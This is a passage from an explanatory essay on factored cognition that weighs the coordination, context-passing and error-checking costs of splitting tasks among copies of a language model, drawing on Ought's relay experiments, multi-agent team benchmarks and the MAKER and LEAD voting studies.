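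H can apply the idea of stability without holding a debate. If a verdict on the transit system needs three estimates that all have to be right, ρ is 3. If H instead finds three lines of evidence, any two of which are enough, ρ falls to 1.5, and a hidden mistake in one of them does no harm by itself. But protecting against an unnoticed hard part in this way adds overhead, because H has to find evidence that the question didn't strictly require and X has to answer more questions than a minimal split would contain.

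## Passing context down and combining the answers

A copy of X that estimates a tunnel's maintenance costs has to know which tunnel, over how many years and at what level of traffic. Someone who works on the whole transit question learns these details along the way. When the parts go to different workers, H has to give each worker the context it needs and then combine the answers into one verdict. Both jobs count toward *R* in the break-even condition, and both tend to grow as the parts get smaller.

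### The same brief, many times over

Suppose the planning office has 500 pages of material that the workers can divide among themselves, and a 20-page brief that all of them need. The brief contains the maps, the population forecast and the definitions of terms.

| Workers | Pages each worker reads | Pages read in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 520 |
| 10 | 70 | 700 |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 500 | 21 | 10,500 |

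Splitting the task among ten workers is worthwhile because each reads 13% as much as someone working alone, while the total amount read rises by only about a third. With 500 workers, the total is 20 times what one person would read alone, and almost everything each worker reads is the brief.

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025), which uses the growth of firms as a guide to adding AI agents, suggests looking at the overhead and benefit of one extra agent. In this example, each extra worker adds 20 pages of reading. The eleventh worker saves each of the others about 4.5 pages, while the hundred-and-first saves each of them a twentieth of a page.

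H also has to read the workers' answers. If each worker writes one page, H reads ten pages from ten workers and 100 pages from a hundred. H could appoint ten coordinators who each condense ten answers into one page, but then nine tenths of what the workers wrote never reaches H. A coordinator who hasn't seen the other groups' results also has to guess which details will matter.

Answers can also fail to fit together. The copy that estimates costs might assume 80,000 riders a day, while the copy that estimates usefulness assumes 120,000. Each answer is reasonable given its assumption, and neither copy can see the conflict. Ten answers form 45 pairs that could conflict in this way, and 100 answers form 4,950. In a good split, the answers in most pairs are unrelated, but somebody has to know which ones are related. If two answers conflict, somebody has to redo at least one part.

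People in a meeting fill many of these gaps without planning to. If a colleague suggests a route that an engineer tried last week, the engineer can say that it failed. A worker in a tree of questions hands in an answer and leaves, so what it learned about failed routes reaches the team only if it guessed that this would be useful and wrote it down. H can ask a new copy to look into a route, but that copy has to repeat the first worker's work.

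### Pointers

A *pointer* is a short name that stands for a larger piece of data. H can ask "What would it cost to maintain the tunnel in #designs?", and the worker can open #designs to the pages about the tunnel. Ought planned to use pointers in questions and answers so that people with only 15 minutes could work on material too long for any of them to read in that time.

Giving workers a pointer to the text instead of a copy can greatly reduce the number of pages they handle. A tree with ten levels of two-way splits contains 2,047 questions, 1,024 of them leaves. If every question came with its own copy of the 500 pages, the workers would receive about a million pages in total. If they receive a pointer instead, and each leaf worker opens two pages, they read 2,048 pages.

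Pointers also help with combining the answers. H can put a pointer to a single ridership forecast into both the question about costs and the question about usefulness, so that neither worker has to assume a figure. But both workers then have to wait for the forecast.

The recursive language models described earlier similarly open only the pieces of the prompt they select. In Anthropic's research system, the lead model saves its plan outside its context because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens, and the plan might otherwise be lost.

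A pointer makes material available, but the worker still has to find the right page. If the reason for high maintenance costs is in an appendix on soil, a worker who doesn't know that soil matters may never open it. Pointers also help little when a worker needs the whole document, for example because the track layout and the timetable depend on each other throughout.

Pointers also don't convey the purpose of a question. Whether a tunnel is "affordable" depends on what else the city wants to build, and a worker can't learn that from a pointer to the tunnel's design. H has to write out the purpose for each worker whose answer depends on it.

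### OpenAI's book summaries

An early project with language models shows what can get lost even when a task is easy to split. In 2021, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels by summarising short passages, then groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the book. The length of the text determined where to cut, so nobody had to search for a split. People could also judge the summary of a passage without reading the rest of the novel, which gave the kind of training signal that amplification is meant to provide.

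Summarising passages separately was difficult because the importance of a passage often depends on other passages. For example, a detective novel might mention a locked drawer on page 10 and its key on page 300. Nothing on page 10 shows that the drawer matters, so a model given only that page may leave the drawer out of its summary, and a model that later combines the summaries can't put it back. OpenAI gave the model summaries of the preceding text along with each passage. These help it recognise characters and earlier events, but they don't include later details such as the key. The finished summaries often read more like lists of events than an account of the story.

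Current models are far more capable than GPT-3, and many can read a whole novel at once. But a better summariser would still leave the drawer out of its summary if given only page 10. Avoiding this requires either more context for each passage or a second pass through the book after reaching the end, and both add to *R*.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought studied how people pass context to one another in a relay experiment that ran from September to November 2018. The players worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a program. One simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code in a shared editor. A second player, who had seen none of this, then took over for ten minutes, and so on. The relay ended when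 someone computed the correct answer, which the website could confirm.

The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, or about 13 to 60 hours for all 40. The relays therefore solved a tenth of the problems in about the time a single person might have needed to solve them all.

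This comparison is rough. Only 25 of the 40 relays had more than five players, so many problems received less than an hour of work, and nobody knows how many would have succeeded with more time. Ought ran no controlled comparison and concluded only that relays with inexperienced players are probably less efficient than working alone. Experienced players might have developed better ways to divide problems and take notes.

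In the longest relay, 41 players spent almost seven hours in total on a problem about counting numbers with certain patterns of digits. They made substantial progress, but one line of their code set a digit's marker to the wrong value, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Ought thinks it probably contributed to the failure. Someone who had written the whole program might have found the line quickly, but each player had only ten minutes and first had to understand the problem and the surrounding code.

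One participant later described a similar difficulty. Some problems came with ten pages of notes and no clear next step, and a few times just reading the notes took the full ten minutes. Turns went best when an earlier player had left a *self-contained subtask*, a part that someone can solve without knowing the larger task. On a problem about primes, for example, the next step was to write a fast primality test, which a player could do in ten minutes without understanding what the test was for.

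Reading time can stop a relay from making progress. Suppose a problem needs 60 minutes of work, players take ten-minute turns, and each turn adds one minute to the time it takes to read the notes. The first player works for ten minutes, the second for nine and the tenth for one. That adds up to 55 minutes of work, and every later player spends the whole turn reading. With 30-minute turns, the third player finishes the problem after 69 minutes in total, even if each turn adds three minutes of reading.

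Players kept the notes short by marking which parts others could skip, crossing out dead ends and sometimes spending entire turns tidying up and listing next steps. Somebody working alone wouldn't need most of this overhead, but it may be the only way to keep the reading time from growing.

Some relays went well. In three attempts at a problem about prize strings, players built quickly on each other's work and reached the right answer. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only about one part in a hundred million in absolute terms, so the problem still counts as unsolved.

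According to a harsher second-hand account that circulated among sceptics, players had about five minutes each, the notes were mostly useless, and eventually one person, usually the same one, ignored them and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Ought gave the time as ten minutes and did not report that the successes came from lone solvers. Its description of the prize-string relays suggests that more than one player contributed to solving at least one problem.

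The relay is also structured differently from amplification. The players worked one after another on the same document, so each could see the whole problem and everything earlier players had left. In a tree, workers see only their own question, which reduces the reading but requires someone to write questions that make sense by themselves. Ought built software called Mosaic for tree-shaped experiments in 2019 and noted that the relay results would matter less if the tree structure turned out to be important.

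### The argument from human organisations

Sceptics about factored cognition think the relay's result was predictable. Companies and government offices have long divided intellectual work, with a great deal of money at stake, and they remain slow and full of misunderstandings. The sceptics think this is mainly because it is hard to coordinate people and design good boundaries between their jobs, not because people are selfish. In their view, most people in a bureaucracy are trying to help.

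The sceptics give the example of a contract. A business owner knows what the contract should achieve but little about the law, and so works with a lawyer who doesn't know the business. The sceptics expect that a business owner who also knew the law would usually write a better contract than the pair. They expect the same when a product designer works with an engineer, or when a home buyer relies on a well-meaning mortgage adviser. For centuries there have been economic incentives to make such pairs work as well as one person with both kinds of knowledge.

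An engineer who had worked in many small hardware teams gave a more detailed reason. Ten people could design a better device than any one of them, but only because they constantly explained things to each other and ended up with largely overlapping knowledge. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was a different algorithm, or the best way to deal with a chip problem was to find out that the customer needed something else. A worker who knows only about the laser can't propose either solution. On this view, the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with 100 who each spent a tenth as long on it.

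A further worry about combining answers is that, in a very large tree, the messages that reach the top could be the ones people feel most compelled to repeat, whether or not they are right. Suppose someone deep in the tree ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If coordinators find the message gripping, they pass it on. This could happen even if everyone is honest.

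Defenders of amplification reply that copies of X, as noted earlier, would not have the conflicting interests that employees have. Economists attribute much of the waste in organisations to such conflicts, as when departments fight over budgets or contractors hide their costs. In many of their models, this waste would largely disappear if everyone wanted the same thing.

The sceptics answer that goodwill alone doesn't get information to the people who need it. They point to startups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal but still had a lot of trouble coordinating. A household during the early pandemic is a clearer example. The housemates trusted each other to report honestly but spent hours every week negotiating which activities were safe enough. Most of the negotiating stopped after they agreed that each person would estimate the infection risk of their own activities and pay the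 house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. The conflict between them had been small, but each person knew things about the downsides and benefits of an outing that the others didn't, and the price conveyed that information without much discussion.

Another reply is that HCH has an unlimited supply of helpers, so it hardly matters if nine tenths of them only explain, index and reconcile. This is a good answer to the claim that overhead makes HCH impossible, but a weaker one for a real system, where someone has to pay for every call to X.

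The most persuasive reply is that, for the same budget, copies of X can use much more elaborate rules of cooperation than people can. Suppose that a careful procedure for writing questions, citing sources and reporting doubts takes 1,000 hours to design. A company with 1,000 employees who each need ten hours to learn it spends another 10,000 hours on training, while a developer can train X on it once, and every copy then follows it. The sceptics accept this difference, but they think that if amplification depends on it, somebody should be testing such procedures on people now.

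The defenders weren't surprised by the relay either. Before anyone had played, one of them predicted that one hard problem would take more than 250 hours of work, over 50 times as long as one person would need. He was more hopeful about a 45-minute problem, and later said he would have been much more optimistic if each player had had 30 minutes.

Human organisations are good evidence about how hard it is to move knowledge between minds, because copies of X also have to put what they know into messages. They are poorer evidence about politics and training, where copies have advantages over people.

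### What a message can lose

Tran and Kiela give a mathematical reason why a lone model should have an advantage. Let *Y* be the right answer to a question, *C* everything that a single agent has in view, including its earlier reasoning, and *M* the messages that members of a team write on the basis of *C*. Write *I*(*Y*; *C*) for the *mutual information* of *Y* and *C*, which measures how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. Then

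*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

This result is called the *data processing inequality*. Suppose a document states that ridership reached 120,000 a day before the bridge closed, and a worker reports only that it reached 120,000 a day. Someone who reads only the report can't tell that the figure dates from before the bridge closed.

The lowest possible error rate with *C* is therefore no higher than with *M*. An agent with access to *C* could write the same messages to itself and apply whatever rule the last member of the team uses to get from the messages to an answer. It would then make the same mistakes, and it might do better by using something that the messages left out.

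The inequality accounts for information but not for the work of using it. For example, RSA-2048 determines its own prime factors, so in this sense the number contains the full answer, but a message stating one of the factors would be far more useful than the number. Comparing a lone agent with a team is therefore fair only if the lone agent also gets the computation that the team spent on its messages, which is why Tran and Kiela give both the same budget of thinking tokens.

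The argument also assumes that the lone agent makes perfect use of *C*. Real models overlook facts in the middle of long texts and get distracted by irrelevant ones. If the agent is in effect working from a damaged version of *C*, we can no longer conclude from the inequality that the messages are worse. A team whose members each read a short, relevant section might preserve more of the important information. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that teams will catch up when contexts are long or noisy, which agrees with the ledger experiment described earlier.

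The experiment described earlier tested only short contexts. At 500 thinking tokens, the model working alone averaged 39.0%. A team of two debaters and a judge-like component that wrote the answer reached 38.0%, and a team with fixed roles, including one member to extract facts and one to point out pitfalls, reached 36.5%. The single agents also used much less of their token allowance than the teams did.

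These averages mix two open models with two Gemini models, whose budget setting is unreliable. A single Gemini call stops showing new reasoning well before it reaches the limit, while a team makes several calls and so produces more. On the two open models, the lone agent averaged 32.5%, the step-by-step team 29.4%, and the team that worked on subtasks in parallel 27.0%. On the Gemini models, the lone agent and the step-by-step team were almost level, at about 45% and 46%. Handing over context therefore probably lowers scores on these questions by closer to three percentage points than the one or two that the overall average suggests.

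It makes sense that the parallel team did worst. If a question asks where the director of a film was born, a worker needs the director's name before it can look up the birthplace. The planner had to treat linked steps as roughly independent, and the component that combined the answers could not rerun the missing step.

### Which tasks gain from a team

Tasks other than linked questions can give very different results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In an *independent* team, the workers never communicate, and a final component joins their outputs. A *centralised* team has a coordinator that hands out work over several rounds. The members of a *decentralised* team discuss the task, and a *hybrid* team has both a coordinator and some discussion.

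Kim and colleagues used up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The teams' percentages are changes relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 30% to 45% counts as +50%.

| Task | Single agent | Highest team result | Lowest team result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
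| Work at a computer's command line | not stated | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | mostly above 45% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The financial questions required an agent to look through news, company filings and other records. A lone agent went through these one at a time and often didn't look widely enough. A coordinator could send workers to different kinds of records and then compare what they had found. The workers needed little from each other, and their answers were easy to combine.

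In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six pieces of diorite into place and crafted the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The lookup took only one step and every agent could see the inventory, so the task didn't need the first two agents, who added only messages.

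This loss is a more serious problem for amplification than high token use. In Minecraft, all four kinds of team gave worse answers than the single agent, so training X on those answers would have made it worse. A larger budget might have helped, but a coordinator who can recognise such tasks could avoid the loss with almost no extra computation by not splitting them.

Kim and colleagues also measured coordination overhead, the extra turns that a team takes compared with one agent. It was 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralised teams, 285% for centralised teams and 515% for hybrid teams. If the figure for centralised teams applies to the financial tasks, the centralised team took 3.85 times as many turns as one agent to answer 1.81 times as many questions correctly, which is about half as many correct answers per turn.

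Kim and colleagues controlled total work less strictly than Tran and Kiela did. They matched the maximum number of iterations by giving each team member fewer, but they did not match tokens, so a team could have used more computation within the same limit. They also tried only 20 problems per configuration for the software and command-line tasks, so small differences there mean little.

They also fitted a statistical formula to all 260 combinations of model, team and task. According to the formula, adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent gets more than about 45% of a task right. This would make sense, because a strong agent leaves the team fewer mistakes to fix while the overhead stays the same. But the threshold is only a tendency, since decentralised teams still did slightly better on office tasks, where the single agent got 62.9% right.

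The formula explains only about 37% of the variation in performance on data held back from the fit. It is better at predicting which kind of team will do best, and correctly identified the best one for 87% of the held-back combinations. It also showed a disadvantage for teams on tasks with many tools. When a team divides a fixed budget, each member may have too little left to work out how to use 16 different tools.

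The best models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models have since overtaken all three. If the 45% threshold holds up, a task that benefited from a team in 2025 may no longer benefit from one with a better model. The boundary would then keep moving towards harder tasks, and a developer would have to measure it again for each new model.

### Token bills and waiting time

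Anthropic's research system is designed for the kind of task that teams do well. The token figures given earlier imply that a team uses about 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. The 90.2% improvement on the company's evaluation would then mean that the team achieved about half as much performance per token as a single agent, close to the estimate for the financial tasks. This calculation is rough because the token figures come from general use, not from that evaluation. The team also used a cheaper model for its workers, so it may have cost less than the token count suggests.

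Anthropic concludes that a task has to be valuable enough to justify the cost of the extra tokens. It considers teams of agents a poor fit when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, as in most programming tasks. It also found that switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved results by more than doubling the older model's token budget did. A developer may therefore get better results by spending on a stronger single model than on a larger team.

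Some of the early waste came from vague instructions. When the lead model asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one worker investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then taught the lead model to give each worker an objective, an answer format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. Longer instructions use extra tokens, but fewer than three workers waste by misunderstanding a short one. Other early versions started 50 workers for simple questions or let agents distract each other with constant updates.

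A team does more work but can finish sooner. Anthropic ran three to five workers in parallel, each using several tools at once, and cut research time on complex questions by up to 90%. The break-even condition leaves out this benefit because it includes only work, not waiting time. A city that needs an answer by Friday might reasonably pay for four times as much computation.

The time a team saves depends on its slowest member. Anthropic's lead model waits for a whole group of workers to finish. Meanwhile, it can't redirect them and they can't consult each other. If four workers take five minutes and a fifth takes 30, the lead model waits 30 minutes. Letting workers report as they finish would shorten the wait, but the lead model would then have to combine answers that arrive at different times and may rest on different information.

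Adding more workers eventually makes coordination take more work. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, software engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examines the same question for teams of AI agents that build applications. As the teams grew, the number of tokens per agent fell until there were around eight agents, then rose.

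Eight agents is not necessarily the best team size, however. Suppose a team of four uses 120,000 tokens per agent and a team of eight uses 100,000. The larger team has the lower average but uses 800,000 tokens in total instead of 480,000. In the measurements, total token use kept rising as teams grew, so larger teams were worth the extra tokens only if they produced better applications or finished them sooner. Past eight agents, the average per agent rose too, which suggests that each added agent also made work for the others.

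## Errors grow with the number of parts, and checking costs work

A task with more parts has more places where something can go wrong. If 100 parts all have to be right, and each is right 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366).

This assumes that mistakes are independent and that a single one ruins the result. Many real tasks can succeed despite some mistakes. For example, a verdict on two transit designs can still be right if an estimate of cleaning costs is off by 5%. But in a long calculation where each part builds on the one before, one early wrong number can make everything after it wrong.

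Errors also build up when a solver works alone. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test in which language models had to write out a long series of moves in a puzzle, using an exact rule to find each move. The models made more mistakes as the series got longer, in a pattern that fits small random errors adding up rather than a failure of reasoning. Splitting a task lets H check each part before the next one begins, but this extra work adds to *R*.

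### Repeating each part

The simplest check is to give each part to three copies of X and take the majority answer. If each copy is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). When *p* is 99%, the majority is right about 99.97% of the time, and a chain of 100 parts succeeds about 97% of the time. This takes 300 calls instead of 100, but H can skip the third copy whenever the first two agree, which lowers the average to about 202.

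If somebody can recognise a right final answer, the team could instead repeat the whole chain until the answer is right. For 100 parts this takes about 273 calls on average, so voting on each part saves few or no calls. For 1,000 parts, repeating the chain takes about 23 million calls on average, while voting among three copies of each part takes 3,000 calls and succeeds 74% of the time.

The copies have to vote early, though. If three copies each work through all 100 parts separately and H compares only their final answers, at least two of them are right just 30% of the time, compared with 37% for one copy alone.

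### Mistakes that copies share

Voting removes only the mistakes that differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from parts that every copy gets wrong in the same way. Then no number of votes can raise the success rate for 100 parts above 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%.

Copies of X are especially likely to share mistakes because they have the same training. If X gives the right answer to a part 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a majority vote of three copies is right only 35% of the time, and a majority vote of a thousand is almost always wrong. H could reword the question for each copy or ask different models, but someone has to write the new wording or pay for the other models.

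Some answers allow a better check than voting. If X claims that 10,403 is 101 × 103, H can multiply the two numbers, and the check works however many copies share a mistaken belief about them. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction between repeating a question and applying a rule that forces the right answer. Few parts of the transit question have such a rule.

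People can also check some of the parts, but not many. A tree with *q* parts at each split and *d* levels has *q*ᵈ leaves, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives this as the number of judgments needed to check them all. With two parts at each split and 20 levels, that is 1,048,576 judgments, which would take a person more than eight working years at one minute each.

### Accuracy falls with depth

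In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues tracked accuracy separately for questions that needed different numbers of splits. In the seating example, the team was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level below, because the team needed several right answers from X to give one right answer. Distillation then reduced accuracy a little further.

Small losses like these could add up over many rounds. Suppose the team needs two right answers from X, and X fails to learn 0.5% of what the team gets right. After *d* levels, X's accuracy is 0.995 raised to the power of 2ᵈ − 1, which is 86% after five levels and 0.6% after ten. By the tenth level, distillation has replaced a tree of about a thousand questions with a single call, but errors have accumulated as if the whole tree had run.

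This calculation is probably too pessimistic. If the team's mistakes are random, the right pattern appears in X's training data much more often than any particular wrong one, so training may filter out some errors, much as voting does. But X will learn a mistake that the team makes consistently, and the next team will build on it. The seating example had only five levels and followed one exact rule, so it can't show how far the losses would build up on messier tasks.

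Christiano and colleagues also protected the procedure against some errors with little extra work. In the shortest-path task, when X gave the first point on a path, H checked whether that point was next to the start and, if it wasn't, returned a question mark instead of a distance. The team also used an average of X's recent versions instead of the latest one, which seemed to make training more stable in early tests.

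### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most ambitious test of checking every part. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that starts with a stack of disks on the first of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

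Language models do badly when they try to write out the whole solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In an earlier study by Apple researchers, they were reliable up to five or six disks and failed completely beyond about eight, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, whose lab built MAKER.

MAKER works through the puzzle like this:

1. It asks a model for a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the new position, which go into the prompt for the following move.
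2. It asks the same question again until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Two answers count as the same only if they match exactly.
3. It throws away any response that is too long or in the wrong format, and asks again.

To calculate how often the voting works, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all wrong responses to a question agree. If *p* is the probability that a response is right, and *p* is above one half, the right answer wins the vote with probability

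1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

The whole chain of *s* moves succeeds with this probability raised to the power of *s*. At *p* = 0.99, a chain of 100 moves succeeds 99% of the time if each decision requires a lead of two votes. The chain takes about 204 calls, almost the same as with a majority of three that stops early, but fails only a third as often. For a million moves, a lead of four votes gives the same 99% success rate. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, because each extra vote in the lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely.

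Each vote adds one to the right answer's lead with probability *p* and takes one away with probability 1 − *p*, so the lead grows by 2*p* − 1 per vote on average. A lead of *k* therefore takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes. If working out a move once takes *c* units of work, a chain of *s* moves takes about *csk*/(2*p* − 1) units. This total grows as *s* log *s*, because *k* grows as log *s*.

### Why larger parts cost more

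Someone could also ask for several moves in one call. If each call covers *m* moves, the expected cost according to Meyerson and colleagues is about

*csk* / (*p*ᵐ⁻¹(2*p* − 1)).

The new factor, *p*ᵐ⁻¹, comes from the requirement that answers match exactly. A response helps to decide the vote only if it is entirely right or gives the most common wrong answer, and long responses rarely do either. For 20 disks, 99% accuracy per move and a 95% chance of finishing without a mistake, the formula gives these costs:

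| Moves per call | Chance that a call gets every move right | Lead needed | Cost per move (in units of *c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 90% | 4 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 3 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 3 | about 70,000 |

Very large parts are clearly a bad idea here, but the formula makes single moves look better than they are. It assumes that a call about ten moves takes ten times as much work as a call about one, although the model has to read the same instructions for both. Suppose reading the instructions takes as much work as working out five moves. Single-move calls then take about 24 units of work per move, ten-move calls 6.7 and hundred-move calls 8.7, so ten-move calls take the least work of the three.

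A less strict vote would also help larger parts. If three ten-move answers agree on the first nine moves, H could accept those nine and ask again about the tenth. But models tend to make more mistakes per move in long responses, which favours small parts, and the formula leaves this out.

### What the run cost

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate on a random sample of moves. Small, cheap models made about as few mistakes per move as more expensive reasoning models, and the error rate stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. Among the proprietary models, GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest expected cost for the whole puzzle, although GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest price per token and o3-mini made the fewest mistakes.

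The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. Kimi K2, the largest model in the comparison, cost $1 and $3. The shortest response in the first round of the run had 256 tokens. At that length, three responses per move would total about 800 million output tokens and cost about $160 with gpt-oss-20B or $2,400 with Kimi K2, excluding prompts. Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini because its connection was more reliable over millions of calls.

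MAKER got all 1,048,575 moves right when it required a three-vote lead for each move. A model that makes a mistake once in 1,000 moves, roughly GPT-4.1 mini's rate in its shorter responses, would have about a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ chance of completing the puzzle with one response per move. Voting succeeded with little more than three times as many calls as that would take. This is very good evidence that checking doesn't have to cancel the gain from splitting, at least when the parts are small and mistakes are mostly random.

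The mistakes weren't entirely random. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves, but this happened much more often, especially when the software tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. In one of them, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it, then kept repeating the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

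Discarding such responses reduced the shared mistakes but didn't remove them. Move 10,241, for example, took 18 votes. In some responses, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of the third peg, for the top disk, which was disk 2. Meyerson and colleagues found no obvious reason why this position was harder than the others.

Discarding responses that fail the format check also adds work. If a fraction *v* passes, the number of responses generated rises by a factor of 1/*v* on average. This is worthwhile when the discarded responses are wrong often enough that keeping them would require a larger lead.

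### When more votes make things worse

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested a similar method on a puzzle with less uniform moves. In Checkers Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row, with one empty cell between them, and must swap places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 195 for 13 checkers of each colour. The prompt again contained the best strategy, and the models made one move per call.

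In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini never had an error rate above 8% on any move with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping it made almost no mistakes on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with 15. If a model always makes the same mistake when it gets such a move wrong, taking more votes makes failure more likely. For a model that gets the move right 40% of the time, the voting formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning with a required lead of three votes and a 2% chance with a lead of ten.

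Voting on single moves stopped working for o4-mini beyond 11 checkers. Pushkin and Abbé attribute this to each part being handled in isolation. A model given only the current position can't detect that a mistake will lead to trouble three moves later, and no later step can undo the mistake.

Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, gives some of the context back. It first asks the model for several independent answers for a single move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, it asks the model to plan eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it, and takes a vote among the plans. This can work well. On GPT-5.2's hardest move with 15 checkers, the model was right half the time when it started from that position, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

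With LEAD, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers in 76% of runs. It used about 7 million tokens per run, compared with 1.5 million for voting on single moves and 460,000 for one answer per move. With 17 checkers, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 80% of runs but used 43.5 million tokens, 74 times as many as with one answer per move. This was partly because its first answers often contained the same mistake, so Pushkin and Abbé had to collect many more to find one that differed. A few hard parts can therefore greatly increase the number of tokens needed to repair errors, even if all the other parts are easy.

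Pushkin and Abbé doubt that MAKER's rules for discarding responses would solve this, but they didn't test them. A simple check on the board's length might have helped a lot. The most common mistake on the hardest moves was to lose or add a checker in a long row of the same colour, which makes the board the wrong length. MAKER's format check rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, and a similar check on the number of cells would catch these boards. If 60% of the answers to a question have the wrong length and the rest are right, then after discarding the wrong ones, each usable answer takes 2.5 calls on average and no vote is needed. Different models also tended to fail on different moves, so mixing models might help where no such check exists.

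### The plan came with the puzzle

MAKER's prompts contain a strategy that works for any even number of disks: move disk 1 to the next peg on every other turn, and on the other turns make the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1. The model only has to apply this rule to the current position. Meyerson and colleagues also decided in advance that each part would be one move, and that the model would need only the previous move and the current position to find the next one.

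The cost formula therefore includes the work of answering the parts, passing on the position and checking, but not *F*, the work of finding the split. Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to test whether models can carry out clear instructions, and they treat finding good splits as a separate, unsolved problem. Cognizant likewise describes the result as the "flawless execution of a known plan".

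For this puzzle, *F* would probably have been small, because the strategy is well known and is the one language models most often suggest when they aren't given one. But voting on the moves can't protect against a mistake in the plan. With 21 disks, the same rule moves the stack to the second peg instead of the third. Even if every copy followed the rule perfectly and every vote were unanimous, the puzzle would still be unsolved after 2,097,151 moves.

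Writing out the parts also takes longer when they aren't all alike. *APWA* (2026), which describes a system for running many AI subtasks in parallel, notes that an ordinary program can define millions of subtasks in almost no time, while a language model can take seconds to describe one. At two seconds each, describing a million moves one after another would take 24 days. The system avoids this with templates that the model fills in many times. MAKER's prompt is in effect one template for the entire puzzle, but the transit question would need many.

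### Letting the model choose the split

Meyerson and colleagues also tested a version of MAKER that has to find its own splits when multiplying large numbers. One agent proposes two simpler problems and a way to combine their answers. Other agents vote on the proposals, solve the smallest problems, and vote on the answers at every level. With up to five levels of splits and enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and reached 95% accuracy with two six-digit numbers. It did better than a single agent in both cases.

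One multiplication takes at least 752 calls if the system splits all the way down to the 32 smallest problems and a proposal needs three votes to win. At each of the 31 splits, the system generates five proposals and five combined answers and collects at least three votes on each set. Choosing the splits takes 248 of the calls, about a third. The experiment is encouraging because it includes *F*, but multiplication is an easy case. Every model has seen the school method for breaking it into smaller products, so the agents mostly have to recall a good split rather than discover one.

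Voting on splits is also harder than voting on moves. A position in the Towers of Hanoi has one right next move, so correct answers match exactly. The transit question has many reasonable splits, so good planners might each propose a different one. Someone then has to judge which is best before seeing any answers to the parts, and copies of X may all choose the same attractive but useless split.

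*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that addresses part of this problem by splitting a task into parts for which several agents will give comparable answers, so that a majority vote makes sense. This further restricts how the task can be split. A vote works better for "How many people live within ten minutes' walk of a station?" than for "Which neighbourhoods does this design neglect?", but the second question may matter more to the verdict.

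## Deciding when to split and when to stop

H can answer a question directly, split it, or keep looking for a better split. The right choice depends on how much work each option takes and how much a better answer is worth.

Let *p* be the chance that a direct answer is right, and *D* the work it takes. Let *q* be the chance that the answer is right if H splits the question, and *S* the total work of splitting, including the search for a split. If a right answer is worth *V*, measured in the same units as the work, H should split when

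(*q* − *p*)*V* > *S* − *D*.

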